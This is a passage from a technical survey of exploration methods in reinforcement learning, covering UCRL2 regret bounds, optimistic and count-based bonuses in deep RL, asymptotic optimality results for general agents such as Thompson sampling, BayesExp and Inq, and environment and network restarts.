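4. Follow that policy until the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state has doubled, then start again.

If the optimistic MDP is accurate, the agent earns nearly as much as possible. If not, the policy leads the agent to where the model is wrong, and the new data shrink the margins there.

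Mistakes cost more in an MDP than in a bandit, because one bad action can take the agent far from the states where it earns well. Jaksch and colleagues measure this by the diameter D. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. D is the largest of these averages. In an MDP with S states and A actions, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps, compared with the best attainable average reward, is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

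34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ)).

This grows roughly as the square root of T, so the average loss per step goes to 0. Some dependence on D is unavoidable, because for any algorithm there is an MDP of the given size and diameter in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT) once T is large enough. If the agent can't get back from some state, D is infinite and the upper bound gives no guarantee.

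### A chain where one wrong step sends the agent back

Random and optimistic exploration differ most when a discovery takes many correct steps in a row. For example, in a chain of n states, an agent has two actions in each state. One moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. The only reward is 1, for moving forward from the last state, which also returns the agent to the start.

An agent that picks actions at random makes n correct choices in a row with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it needs about 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a million for 20 states and 10¹⁵ for 50. Epsilon-greedy choice can take many more attempts. If a small reward near the start has taught the agent to prefer the backward action everywhere, and it moves forward only in the 1% of steps where it is required to, ten states take about 10²⁰ attempts.

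An optimistic agent that knows the chain is deterministic has only 2n state-action pairs to try. It can reach and try each untried pair within n steps, so it finds the reward within 2n² steps. For 20 states that is 800 steps, compared with about two million for the random agent.

UCRL2 allows random transitions, but its guarantee is weaker. Jaksch and colleagues use the regret bound to derive a number of steps, polynomial in D, S and A, after which the average loss is below any chosen level. The chain has a diameter of n − 1 and a best average reward of 1/n, so the number of steps needed to guarantee at least half that reward with 95% confidence grows as n⁶ times a logarithm. The constants are so large that this number is below the random agent's expected time only for chains of more than about 50 states. The theorem therefore shows that UCRL2 is faster than the random agent on long chains,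 but it's a poor forecast of how long UCRL2 would take on a short one.

The chain also shows where the 1% requirement in the running example would fail. In that example, a single step under the new rule revealed its reward. If the benefits appeared only after ten steps in a row, an agent that decided separately at each step whether to try the rule would almost never see them. An agent that started a ten-step trial with probability 0.01 at each step would need only one trial, which would begin after 100 steps on average.

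### Networks that start out pessimistic

All these methods rely on a table that lists every state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which estimates values for states the agent has never seen by generalising from those it has. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) observed in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* that the usual ways of initialising a network produce estimates near 0. In the many tasks where rewards are never negative, 0 is the lowest possible value, so the agent starts out pessimistic.

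Their simplest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0.1 and 1. Like the greedy Q-learning program described earlier, a greedy agent whose estimates start at 0 stays with whichever action it happens to take first, so half the time it receives 0.9 less reward than it could on every step, forever. Adding a novelty bonus to the reward does not help, because the agent collects the bonus only for the action it has tried, which raises that action's estimate further.

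Starting the network with high estimates doesn't solve the problem either. In a small regression task, Rashid and colleagues set ten networks to output about 3 everywhere and trained them on a few low data points. After training, the networks' outputs varied widely in the regions without data, and many had dropped. Training on familiar states can thus remove the optimism about unfamiliar ones before the agent reaches them.

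Their remedy, called OPIQ, keeps the optimism outside the network. The agent adds a bonus to each estimate,

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ,

where N counts how often it has taken action a in state s, and C and M set the size of the bonus and the speed at which it shrinks. In the example with two actions, take C = 1 and M = 2. Both actions start at 1. After one try, the poor action is worth 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, so the agent tries the other one next. OPIQ uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to value the next state in its updates, which draws the agent back to states where it has left some action untried. In the tabular version, with a further bonus on the reward and M of at least 1, the regret bound is of the same order as that of an earlier algorithm that starts with optimistic estimates.

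Rashid and colleagues tested OPIQ against variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. In a chain of 100 states, the agent had 109 steps per episode to reach a reward of 1 at the far end, or could collect 0.001 at the near end. OPIQ clearly did best, while a DQN with a count-based reward bonus did not find the far end reliably. In a maze with a single reward, none of the rival methods found the goal, but a reduced version of OPIQ did. This version differed from the DQN with reward bonuses only in adding the optimistic term when choosing actions, so the comparison is the best evidence that optimism about untried actions made the difference. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, OPIQ reliably reached 12 rooms, more than the other methods, within a quarter of the usual training time.

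The researchers ran each method only 4 to 20 times. OPIQ also depends on a good way of counting visits to each state. Two images from a game are rarely identical, so the agent has to group similar ones. It treats nearly everything as new if the groups are too small, and mistakes unexplored places for familiar ones if they are too large.

### Exploration bonuses in 2025 and 2026

The problem that Rashid and colleagues described persists six years later. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, write that most work still uses simple methods such as epsilon-greedy choice. They suggest this is partly because reward bonuses encourage an agent to return to a surprising state but not to visit a state for the first time.

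Their algorithm, VBE, gives untried actions a bonus without counting visits. It creates a network with random, fixed outputs and works out rewards for which those outputs would be the correct values. A second network is trained to predict these values from the agent's experience. Where the agent has little experience, the second network is still wrong, and the size of its error serves as the bonus. The researchers tested VBE on Deepsea, an N × N grid in which a random agent reaches the far corner with probability 1/2ᴺ per episode. With all rewards removed and N = 50, VBE visited all 1,275 reachable states within 10,000 episodes. Two popular methods based on reward bonuses largely stopped finding new states early on.

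VBE beat an ensemble method in all six Atari games tested, but did about as well as the reward bonuses overall, and no method did well in Private Eye. Wahab and colleagues know of no theoretical guarantee that their bonus shrinks to zero, although it always did in their experiments. They also found that in River Swim, a standard test, ordinary random initialisation tends to favour the correct action. This accidental prior makes some algorithms look better than they are, so they reversed the input to remove the advantage.

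Other recent work changes how agents come to try actions they rate poorly. *Counteractive RL* (2026) makes the agent explore by taking the action its network currently values least. Early in training, this choice is almost random, but on average it gives the network a larger error to learn from. *ReversedQ* (2026) addresses the opposite risk, too much optimism. Learning was considerably faster when initial estimates equalled the highest reward the agent could still collect, instead of twice that amount as in an earlier algorithm.

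Posterior sampling needs no bonus, but it explores only as much as the prior allows. In the running example it would draw the hopeful hypothesis with probability 1 − w at each step, so it would switch after 10 steps on average at w = 0.9, and after a million at w = 0.999999. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) avoids such pessimism with a prior that gives anything untried an expected reward of half the maximum. It reports that this prior was enough for problems with horizons of up to 50 steps, and that the designer needs to know only the maximum reward.

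Researchers have also used count-based bonuses to train language models to reason. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that these bonuses are easy to compute, while the methods with guarantees for more general kinds of value estimates are not. *Count Counts* (2025) found that giving a bonus on too many steps makes training unstable and leads to aimless exploration, so its method filters the bonuses and limits their size.

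*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that some novelty bonuses also waste many samples on random or uninformative states, and rewards the agent for learning progress instead. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, proved that the objective itself can be at fault, even if the agent maximises it perfectly. In their example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and keeping a display on. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows.

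Inspection is more informative, because the agent could simulate the display. Yet under a standard count-based bonus, every policy that maximises the total bonus over 64 or more steps skips the inspection, because the display keeps producing a greater variety of observations. A reward for surprising observations has the same effect. Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs can avoid this. Viteri and colleagues show that if the agent has finitely many hypotheses and gives each some weight, a strictly more informative policy always has a higher undiscounted total information gain.

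## Agents that learn to act well in any computable environment

Q-learning and UCRL2 can correct a mistaken estimate because the agent keeps returning to the same states. Many tasks don't allow this. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot talking to a person who never returns to the same state. For such tasks, theorists assume only that the true environment is on the agent's list of hypotheses, which may contain every computable environment. They ask whether the agent eventually acts as well as it can.

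### Three definitions of long-run optimality

Let hₜ be the history before step t. V*(hₜ) is the highest value that any policy could still achieve from there in the true environment, and V(hₜ) is the value of the agent's own policy. The agent's shortfall is dₜ = V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ). An asymptotically optimal agent is one whose shortfall disappears in the long run in every environment on the list, in one of three senses:

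- **Strong:** dₜ → 0 with probability 1.
- **In mean:** E[dₜ] → 0.
- **Weak:** (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n → 0 with probability 1.

We can see how these differ in a bandit where one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The table describes four agents that usually pull the good lever but sometimes pull the bad one. Leike uses the third agent as an example.

| When the agent pulls the bad lever | Strong | In mean | Weak |
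|---|---|---|---|
| At step t with probability 1/t, decided afresh at each step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As above, but always twice in a row | No | Yes | Yes |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | No | No | Yes |
| With probability 1/n, at every step from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 | No | Yes | No |

The first agent is strongly optimal even though it pulls the bad lever infinitely often. V(hₜ) is an expectation over the agent's future random choices, so a 1/t chance of a bad pull reduces it by at most 1/t. The second agent, once it has made the first pull of a pair, is committed to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, its shortfall at that point is at least 0.01. This keeps happening, though it becomes ever less likely at any given step.

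The third agent's bad pulls come at fixed times, so the expected shortfall at those times does not shrink either. But there are only 20 of them in the first million steps, too few to affect the average. The fourth agent is unlikely to be in a bad block at any particular late step, but it will enter infinitely many of them, and by the end of each one it has spent at least half of its steps so far on the bad lever. Strong optimality implies the other two kinds, but neither of those implies the other.

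### Why a Bayesian agent stops looking

Orseau (2010) showed in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI is not always optimal, even in the long run. The earlier example of an agent that explores and then gives up used one particular prior, but Orseau's result holds for every fixed prior that gives all computable environments some weight, however sensible that prior is.

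Leike's proof uses an agent at a fork. One action gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the agent at the fork. The other, taken at step t, starts a detour without reward that lasts until the remaining discount weight falls to 1/t of its value at step t. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour takes 459 steps if it starts at step 100 and 917 if it starts at step 10,000.

1. Suppose the agent takes the detour infinitely often. Each time, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t.
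2. By on-policy convergence, the agent's own estimate of this value must also approach 0.
3. The true environment is deterministic and always predicts correctly, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w. The agent can therefore always expect at least 0.5w from staying at the fork, and it would not choose a plan it considers worth less than that.
4. The agent must therefore stop taking the detour after some step T.

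In an environment that is identical up to step T, but where the other action gives a reward of 1 from then on, the agent behaves exactly as before. Its shortfall is 0.5 at every later step, so it is not even weakly optimal. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect, because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

A theorem of Hutter's implies that if some other policy explored enough, a Bayesian agent that learned from the resulting history would act optimally, so the agent's way of forming beliefs doesn't cause the failure. One remedy would be to explore until the agent knows enough and then switch to the Bayesian policy, but the agent can't tell when to switch without comparing its estimates with the true environment, which it doesn't know.

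### Limits on other agents

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) extended the negative results to agents that need not be Bayesian. They considered all deterministic computable environments and all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action after the same history.

They first proved that no such policy is strongly optimal, for any computable discount function. Suppose an environment pays 0.5 for the action "up" and 0 for "down". With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the weight. A policy that is about to play "down" for 29 steps therefore has a value below 0.375, so a strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely many times. After the last such run, the environment could change so that playing "down" 29 times in a row earns a reward of 1 on the 29th "down" and every later one. The policy would never discover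 this, and its value would be at most 0.5, while always playing "down" would be worth about 0.75.

Their second result is that no computable policy is even weakly optimal. If a program can compute the policy, a computable environment can predict the policy's next action and give a reward of 1 only for other actions. The policy then always gets 0 when it could have had 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification extends this to policies that use random numbers. For example, an environment with two actions could reward whichever one the policy is less likely to choose, which limits the policy's average reward to 0.5.

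The third result is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal with discount weights of 1/(k(k + 1)). These weights make an agent look further ahead as it ages, because at step t it gives as much weight to the next t steps as to everything after them. A valuable reward may then appear only after a test that lasts as long as the agent has already been running. An agent that runs such tests infinitely often keeps losing a fixed fraction of its average value, and an agent that eventually stops testing may miss the reward.

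### Why single random steps are not enough

In finite MDPs, epsilon-greedy choice with a fading exploration rate is enough for convergence, but in general environments it can fail. Suppose the agent tries its less favoured action with probability 1/t at step t, and this action unlocks a large reward only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of trying it at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. The agent therefore tries it at those steps only finitely often, and with probability 29% it never does. In MDPs the remedy is to count visits to each state, but this doesn't help an agent that never sees the same state twice.

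The other failure occurs even if the opportunity is always available. The probability of exploring at both step t and step t + 1 is 1/(t(t + 1)), and these probabilities also have a finite sum. The agent will therefore explore twice in a row only finitely many times, and runs of 29, which the example above requires, are even rarer. With a constant rate of 0.01, a run of 29 would eventually occur, but only after about 10⁵⁸ steps on average, and the agent would continue to lose reward by exploring forever.

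Lattimore and Hutter therefore let their agent explore in bursts. At step t, it starts a burst with probability 1/t and takes random actions for about ln t steps. Between bursts, it acts optimally for the first environment on its list that fits everything it has seen. The bursts grow longer than any fixed horizon, so the agent will eventually, by chance, follow the best plan for long enough to refute a wrong hypothesis that had kept it from trying that plan. Under geometric discounting, this agent is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment, with probability 1.

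The first hypothesis on the agent's list may be the false one that every departure from some policy leads to ruin. The agent explores in bursts regardless, and its first departure from the policy refutes the hypothesis. But learning this way can take extremely long. The agent explores on only about 95 of its first million steps. It would need about a billion random steps to get 29 downs in a row by chance, and it could not expect to have taken that many until a step whose number has about 20,000 digits.

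### Acting on one hypothesis for a whole horizon

Random bursts waste most of their steps on plans that no hypothesis recommends. Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, explores only in ways that would be best if some hypothesis were true. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapted it to general environments by making the agent stick to each hypothesis for longer. The agent repeats two steps:

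1. Draw one environment at random from the posterior.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment until all but a small fraction ε of the discount weight has passed. This fraction shrinks towards 0 as the agent gets older.

This agent is provably asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable list of environments that contains the true one. The environments may be random, and the result needs no assumption about the discount function.

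Leike explains the idea by sorting the hypotheses into three groups. Some have a best policy that is also nearly optimal in the true environment, and drawing one of these does no harm. Others are too hopeful, and the agent notices when it acts on them and earns less than they predicted. The remaining ones are too pessimistic, and acting on them may teach the agent nothing, just as in the running example. But the posterior weight of the true environment does not go to 0, so the agent keeps drawing good hypotheses too. It then earns more than the pessimistic ones predicted, and they lose weight. (The actual proof uses a different argument, because in a random environment the agent may simply have been lucky or unlucky.)

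This is also how the agent overcomes a dogmatic prior. If that prior is built with ε = 0.01, the ordinary mixture has a weight of 1/101. Suppose the mixture favours the new learning rule, and the agent follows each draw for 459 steps. On average, it draws the hypothesis of ruin 100 times before it first draws the mixture, so it keeps the old rule for about 45,900 steps. The theorem sets no limit on this delay. A designer could keep the agent's behaviour arbitrarily close to the stuck Bayesian agent's for any chosen length of time by putting enough weight on the hypothesis of ruin.

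Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, for the same reason as the second agent in the table. In an example by Leike and colleagues, taking two exploratory steps in a row may earn a reward of 1 from some unknown date on. The agent keeps checking even if that date never comes. After each first step, it would do better to turn back, but it follows the plan for the hypothesis it has drawn. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new hypothesis at every step would solve this problem under strong assumptions about discounting, though Leike calls this very inefficient in practice. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the 2016 paper leaves that question open.

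Exploring like this can also lose much of the reward the agent is trying to maximize. In another of their examples, lever 1 pays 0.999, exactly one of 1,000 other levers pays 1, and the rest pay 0. Over 1,000 steps, the Bayesian agent keeps pulling lever 1 and loses 1 unit of reward compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling searches for the best lever and loses about 500.

The 2016 paper also gives conditions under which these losses become negligible on average. In a recoverable environment, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible up to step t can switch to the best policy and from then on do almost as well as an agent that followed it from the start, with the gap going to 0 as t grows. If the discount weights also fall steadily and the horizon grows more slowly than t, any agent that is optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps.

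This condition is very demanding under geometric discounting. The agent's horizon does not grow over time, so the agent would have to be able to recover ever faster. Even a finite environment in which some policy can always get from any state to any other may not meet the condition. Such an environment does meet it if the agent's horizon grows without limit.

### Exploring in order to learn

An agent can also explore for information directly. The expected information gain of a plan is the average relative entropy between the agent's beliefs after following the plan and its beliefs now. In the running example, a single trial of the new rule reveals which hypothesis is true, so its expected information gain is

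w ln(1/w) + (1 − w) ln(1/(1 − w)).

This is 0.325 for w = 0.9 and 0.056 with a weight of 1/101 on the truth, as under the dogmatic prior. The formula does not include the agent's estimate of the reward, so a belief that the new rule is ruinous makes the trial less informative only to the extent that the agent is sure of it. Following the old rule doesn't change w, so the information stays available until the agent tests the new rule.

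BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, compares this quantity with a threshold that falls towards 0. At each step, the agent finds the plan with the greatest expected information gain over its horizon. If the gain exceeds the threshold, the agent follows the plan for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayesian policy. With a threshold of 1/√t, the agent in the example would test the new rule at step 10 for w = 0.9, and at step 325 with the weight of 1/101. If it gave the truth a weight of one in a million, it would test the rule after about 4.6 billion steps.

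BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that the horizon doesn't shrink over time and that the horizon divided by the threshold grows more slowly than t. The second condition keeps exploration from taking up too much of the agent's life. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a limited amount of information to gain, so the expected number of exploration phases is at most proportional to 1/threshold, and each phase lasts one horizon. Any discount function whose horizon grows more slowly than t allows a suitable threshold. Lattimore and Hutter had predicted in 2011 that adding some kind of exploration component would make AIXI weakly optimal.

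Leike and colleagues point out that BayesExp explores the whole list of environments and learns to predict the results even of policies it doesn't follow. Thompson sampling tests only policies that are optimal under some hypothesis, so it may never learn what other policies would do.

### Inq and strong optimality

BayesExp commits itself to a whole phase of exploration, so its value drops whenever a phase begins. Cohen and colleagues avoided this with Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. For every length m, Inq considers the m-step "expedition" with the greatest expected information gain. It considers expeditions that would start now and also those that would have started up to m − 1 steps ago, so that it can carry on with one it has begun. It takes the next action of each of these expeditions with probability

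min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant. With the remaining probability, it takes the action that the Bayesian policy recommends. There are m possible starting times for each length, so the caps add up to 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) + … = 1, and the probabilities never exceed 1 in total.

Inq has to choose the expedition again at every step, so it never commits to finishing one. The probability of choosing both steps of a two-step expedition is at most 1/144, and for all three steps of a three-step expedition it is at most 1/46,656, so long expeditions are very rare. While Inq still has much to learn, it may explore on most steps. Once little is left to learn, its exploration probabilities are small, and even in the middle of an expedition it is likely to return to the Bayesian policy at the next step.

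In the running example with η = 1 and a weight of 1/101 on the truth, the one-step expedition alone makes Inq switch with probability 0.056 at each step. Inq would test the new rule within about 18 steps on average, while BayesExp, with the threshold above, waits until step 325.

Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, random ones included. The proof has four main steps:

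1. The prior has finite entropy, so the total information that Inq can expect to gain is finite.
2. If the probability of some expedition kept returning to a level above 0, Inq would complete it again and again and gain an infinite amount of information. All exploration probabilities therefore go to 0.
3. They can do so only if even the most informative expeditions have almost nothing left to teach. Since the true environment keeps a positive weight, Inq's predictions for any plan of a given length then become accurate.
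4. With accurate predictions, the Bayesian policy is almost optimal, and Inq follows it almost all the time.

Cohen and colleagues also compared approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simple grid-worlds, where the agent has to find a cell that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They averaged the results over 50 runs. In a 10 × 10 grid, all three did about equally well. In a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, probably because Thompson sampling often drew a hypothesis that put the reward more than six steps away, beyond its planner's range, and then moved at random. These tests suggest that seeking information works well when exploring means visiting new places, but they provide little evidence about how the agents recover from a very pessimistic prior.

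### How Inq fits with the impossibility result

Lattimore and Hutter's first impossibility result covers only deterministic policies, so Inq does not contradict it. If a deterministic policy is going to play down 29 times in a row, that is already fixed when the run begins, so its value is low at the start. An agent that decides afresh at each step and by now rarely explores is unlikely to complete the run, even after 28 downs. Its value therefore stays close to 0.5 throughout, and it can complete such runs repeatedly without a lasting shortfall, like the first agent in the table. The impossibility proof needs a step after which the policy makes no more such runs, and a random policy need not have one.

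Inq's exploration probabilities depend on what it can still learn. If false beliefs lead Inq to overlook a better plan, testing that plan remains informative, so the probability of running the test doesn't fall to zero before Inq has run it. Randomness alone would not be enough, since an agent with an exploration rate of 1/t would eventually stop making long runs of exploratory actions.

The second result still applies, but only to computable policies, and Inq is not computable. Inq does not contradict the third result either, because Cohen and colleagues assume a bounded horizon. This means that for any fraction, some fixed number of steps leaves at most that fraction of the remaining discount weight for later, whatever the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) do not. If the horizon kept growing, it might do so faster than Inq could learn to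 predict that far ahead. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues suspected that no agent with an unbounded horizon could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they had no proof.

### Optimism without a fixed set of states

Optimism, the idea behind R-max and UCRL2, also works in general environments if the list of hypotheses is short enough. Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter developed optimistic agents for this setting between 2012 and 2015. In the simplest case, the agent has a finite list of deterministic environments. It picks the one with the highest attainable value, follows the best policy for that environment, and picks again only when an observation contradicts it.

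As long as the chosen hypothesis predicts correctly, the agent gets the reward it expected, which is at least as much as the best policy for the true environment would get. Serious losses can therefore occur only shortly before the hypothesis is refuted. Unlike the other guarantees, this one gives a numerical bound. With a discount factor of 0.99 and N hypotheses, the shortfall exceeds 0.01 on at most 459 × (N − 1) steps, or 45,441 steps for 100 hypotheses.

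The agent doesn't use prior weights, so a dogmatic prior has no effect on it. In the running example, it would switch to the new rule on the first step if the list contained the hypothesis that this rule gives a reward of 0.8. But a list of all computable environments always contains some that fit the history so far and give a reward of 1 forever after the next untried sequence of actions, so an optimistic agent with that list would always have another wrong hypothesis to act on. Sunehag and Hutter therefore let the agent add hypotheses gradually when the list is infinite.

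### Speed, computability and losses on the way

The theorems about Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq guarantee that the agent will eventually overcome its pessimism, but they give no rate of convergence, so this could take longer than any real machine could run. Leike notes that the usual kind of bound, which limits the time until the error is probably small, is impossible in general environments.

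The lack of computability may matter less than it first appears, because an environment that defeats a computable policy has to simulate that policy and so must be about as complex as the policy itself. Lattimore and Hutter argue that the world is generally not hostile in this way, although an environment that contains another learner could lead to an arms race. Smaller classes of environments also avoid the problem. With a source of random numbers, a computer could run their burst agent on finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards, and Inq would be computable for any finite list of environments. Leike's thesis also describes a weakly optimal agent that is "limit computable", which means that a program can produce guesses at each of its actions that eventually settle on the right one, but nobody can tell from the guesses when they have settled.

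More seriously, all three definitions ignore what the agent loses along the way, because they compare it with the best policy from its current situation, not from its starting point. In the running example, suppose the new rule does pay 0 forever. An agent that switches to it then gets 0 whatever it does, so its shortfall is 0 and it counts as optimal. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about an agent that destroys itself on its first step. Leike and colleagues observe that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain a hidden treasure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* formalizes this observation by proving that such agents end up destroyed or incapacitated in sufficiently dangerous environments.

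## Random restarts of the environment, the network and the beliefs

The agents in the previous section have to find their mistakes within a single lifetime. Programmers often deal with a stuck search more crudely, by restarting it from a random point. In a reinforcement learner, they can restart the environment, the agent's neural network or its beliefs. Restarting the environment helps an agent that can't reach informative situations, and restarting the network helps one that can't learn from the data it already has. An agent whose prior keeps it from exploring needs new beliefs.

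### What a restart can achieve

Let q now stand for the chance that a single restart leads the agent to correct its mistake. If the restarts are independent, the chance that at least one of k restarts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

For q = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 89%.

A deterministic Bayesian agent that restarts from the same prior and receives the same experience will repeat all its choices, so its q is 0 and no number of restarts will help. Restarts can also share a fault. Suppose there is a 50% chance that each restart succeeds with probability 0.4 and a 50% chance that none can succeed. A single restart then works 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is only about 50%, and further restarts add almost nothing.

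A restart therefore has to vary the part that is at fault. In the running example, that part is the weight w the agent gives to the hypothesis that the new learning rule is ruinous. If each restart draws w uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent switches whenever w is below 0.375, so q is 0.375. After five restarts, the chance that it has switched is 90%.

The restart also must not depend on the agent's own judgement that it is worthwhile. An agent with w = 0.9 values the switch at 0.08 and the old rule at 0.5. It would value a single redraw of its beliefs at

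0.375 × 0.08 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.34,

and would turn it down. The true value is 0.61, because the switch is really worth 0.8. A timer or an outside supervisor can impose the restart anyway, as long as the agent can't disable it.

### Starting from other states

Suppose a designer can start half of all episodes with the new learning rule already in place, and the agent keeps its memory between episodes. The pessimist then doesn't have to choose the switch. It starts under the new rule, receives a reward of 0.8, and w falls to 0. If the new rule gave a reward of 0, the next restart would take the agent out of the trap.

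In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) use the term "restart distribution" for a fixed distribution μ, chosen by the designer, from which the environment draws the agent's next state. This requires less than a full model of the environment, but much more than what they call "irreversible" experience, where the agent has to follow one trajectory. In *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour regard that uninterrupted setting as the most realistic.

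Kakade and Langford describe a chain of n states, where two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. Random play takes 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to get from the far end to the goal, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps for n = 50. With restarts spread evenly over the chain, the agent begins next to the goal about once in 50 episodes. Once it has learned what to do there, it can learn what to do one state further back, and so on.

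In another example, a learner reduces the evidence it collects as it learns. It adjusts its action probabilities to increase its average reward, and it initially spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in another. As it learns to stay in the first state, it visits the second less often and so learns less there. The share of time it spends in the second state falls as low as one part in ten million, and its average reward hardly improves for a very long time.

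How much restarts help depends on μ. Kakade and Langford's algorithm makes small changes to the policy, mixing in a little of a better one each time. It stops once no alternative has an average advantage of 2ε or more, where the advantage is the gain from choosing differently for a single step, in the states that the agent visits after restarts. On a scale where values lie between 0 and 1, the final policy's shortfall from its real starting point is then at most

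2ε/(1 − γ)² × the largest value of d(s)/μ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and d(s) is the discounted share of time that the best policy spends in state s. In the running example, the best policy spends nearly all its time under the new rule. The ratio is about 2 if half of the restarts begin there, and about 1,000 if one in a thousand does. If none do, it is infinite and there is no guarantee.

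The algorithm stops after at most 72/ε² rounds. For the 50-state chain with uniform restarts, a discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, this limit is about 7 × 10¹⁵ rounds, which is no better than random play. The algorithm has an advantage only in longer chains, because at a fixed discount factor the limit grows with the square of the number of states, while the time for random play doubles with each added state.

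Kakade and Langford suggest choosing μ using prior knowledge of which states a good policy visits. This could bring the original problem back, since a designer who shares the agent's pessimism might leave out the states that would correct it.

*Go-Explore* (2019) builds up its restart points as it learns. It keeps an archive of "cells", which represent interestingly different game states. The archive at first contains only the starting state. The algorithm repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it without taking random actions, and explores randomly from there. A later phase turns the best trajectories into a robust policy.

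Restoring saved states can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. In the earlier 50-state chain, where every wrong step sends the agent back to the start, random play needs about 10¹⁵ attempts. If each attempt instead restores a randomly chosen state from the agent's archive and tries one random action, an agent with i states in its archive makes the next discovery with probability 1/(2i), so it needs about 2,550 attempts on average.

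*TopoExplore* (2026) compares two ways to return to a cell on a grid. The program can restore a saved simulator state or, if the environment is deterministic, replay the actions that led there. Replaying uses up steps, so if each episode lasts T steps, an agent that replays can reach at most 2T² + 2T + 1 cells, or 20,201 for T = 100. Restoring saved states removes this limit.

As of 2024, Go-Explore had the best results of any method on Montezuma's Revenge. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) examines what such restarts make possible in theory. In the paper's model, the agent may return during training to any state it has already seen, but its final policy has to work without restarts.

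One benefit is that the agent can separate errors in its estimates from bad luck. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0 with equal probability, and the agent correctly values the action at 0.5. Each observation differs from this estimate by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 even though the estimate is correct. If the agent can go back and repeat the action many times, it can average the results and see that its estimate is right.

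Mhammedi and colleagues use this in an algorithm, SimGolf. They prove that it is sample-efficient if its list of candidate value functions includes the optimal one, while earlier methods needed much stronger assumptions about the list. The environment must also have low "coverability", meaning that some single distribution over states and actions gives reasonably good coverage of everything that any policy can reach. Coverability is similar to Kakade and Langford's ratio, but here nobody has to know the distribution. SimGolf requires too much computation to be practical. A second algorithm, RVFS, requires less but needs stronger assumptions.

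Returning to familiar states does not by itself make an agent try anything new, so SimGolf also relies on optimism. Restarts would also help a Bayesian agent. If a restart could undo the switch in the running example, the agent would test the new rule whenever w was below 0.984, as in the reversible version with a discount factor of 0.99. If rewards during training didn't count, the agent would lose nothing by testing the rule and would do so for any w below 1.

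### Resetting the network

Restarting the environment gives the agent new data, but some agents fail to learn from data they already have. Deep reinforcement learners usually store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them many times. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that this repeated training can cause a primacy bias, in which the network fits its earliest experience so closely that it stops learning from later experience.

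In an extreme test, an agent learning to control a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points and then updated its network 100,000 times on them. The agent did not recover even after almost a million further steps of normal training.

In another experiment on the same task, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. Its data were adequate, because a newly initialised agent given the same replay buffer quickly approached the best possible performance. In a different task, an agent without resets learned nothing useful, although about 2% of the trajectories in its buffer reached the goal.

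Their remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. They tested it on three algorithms that were well established at the time.

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated movement | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
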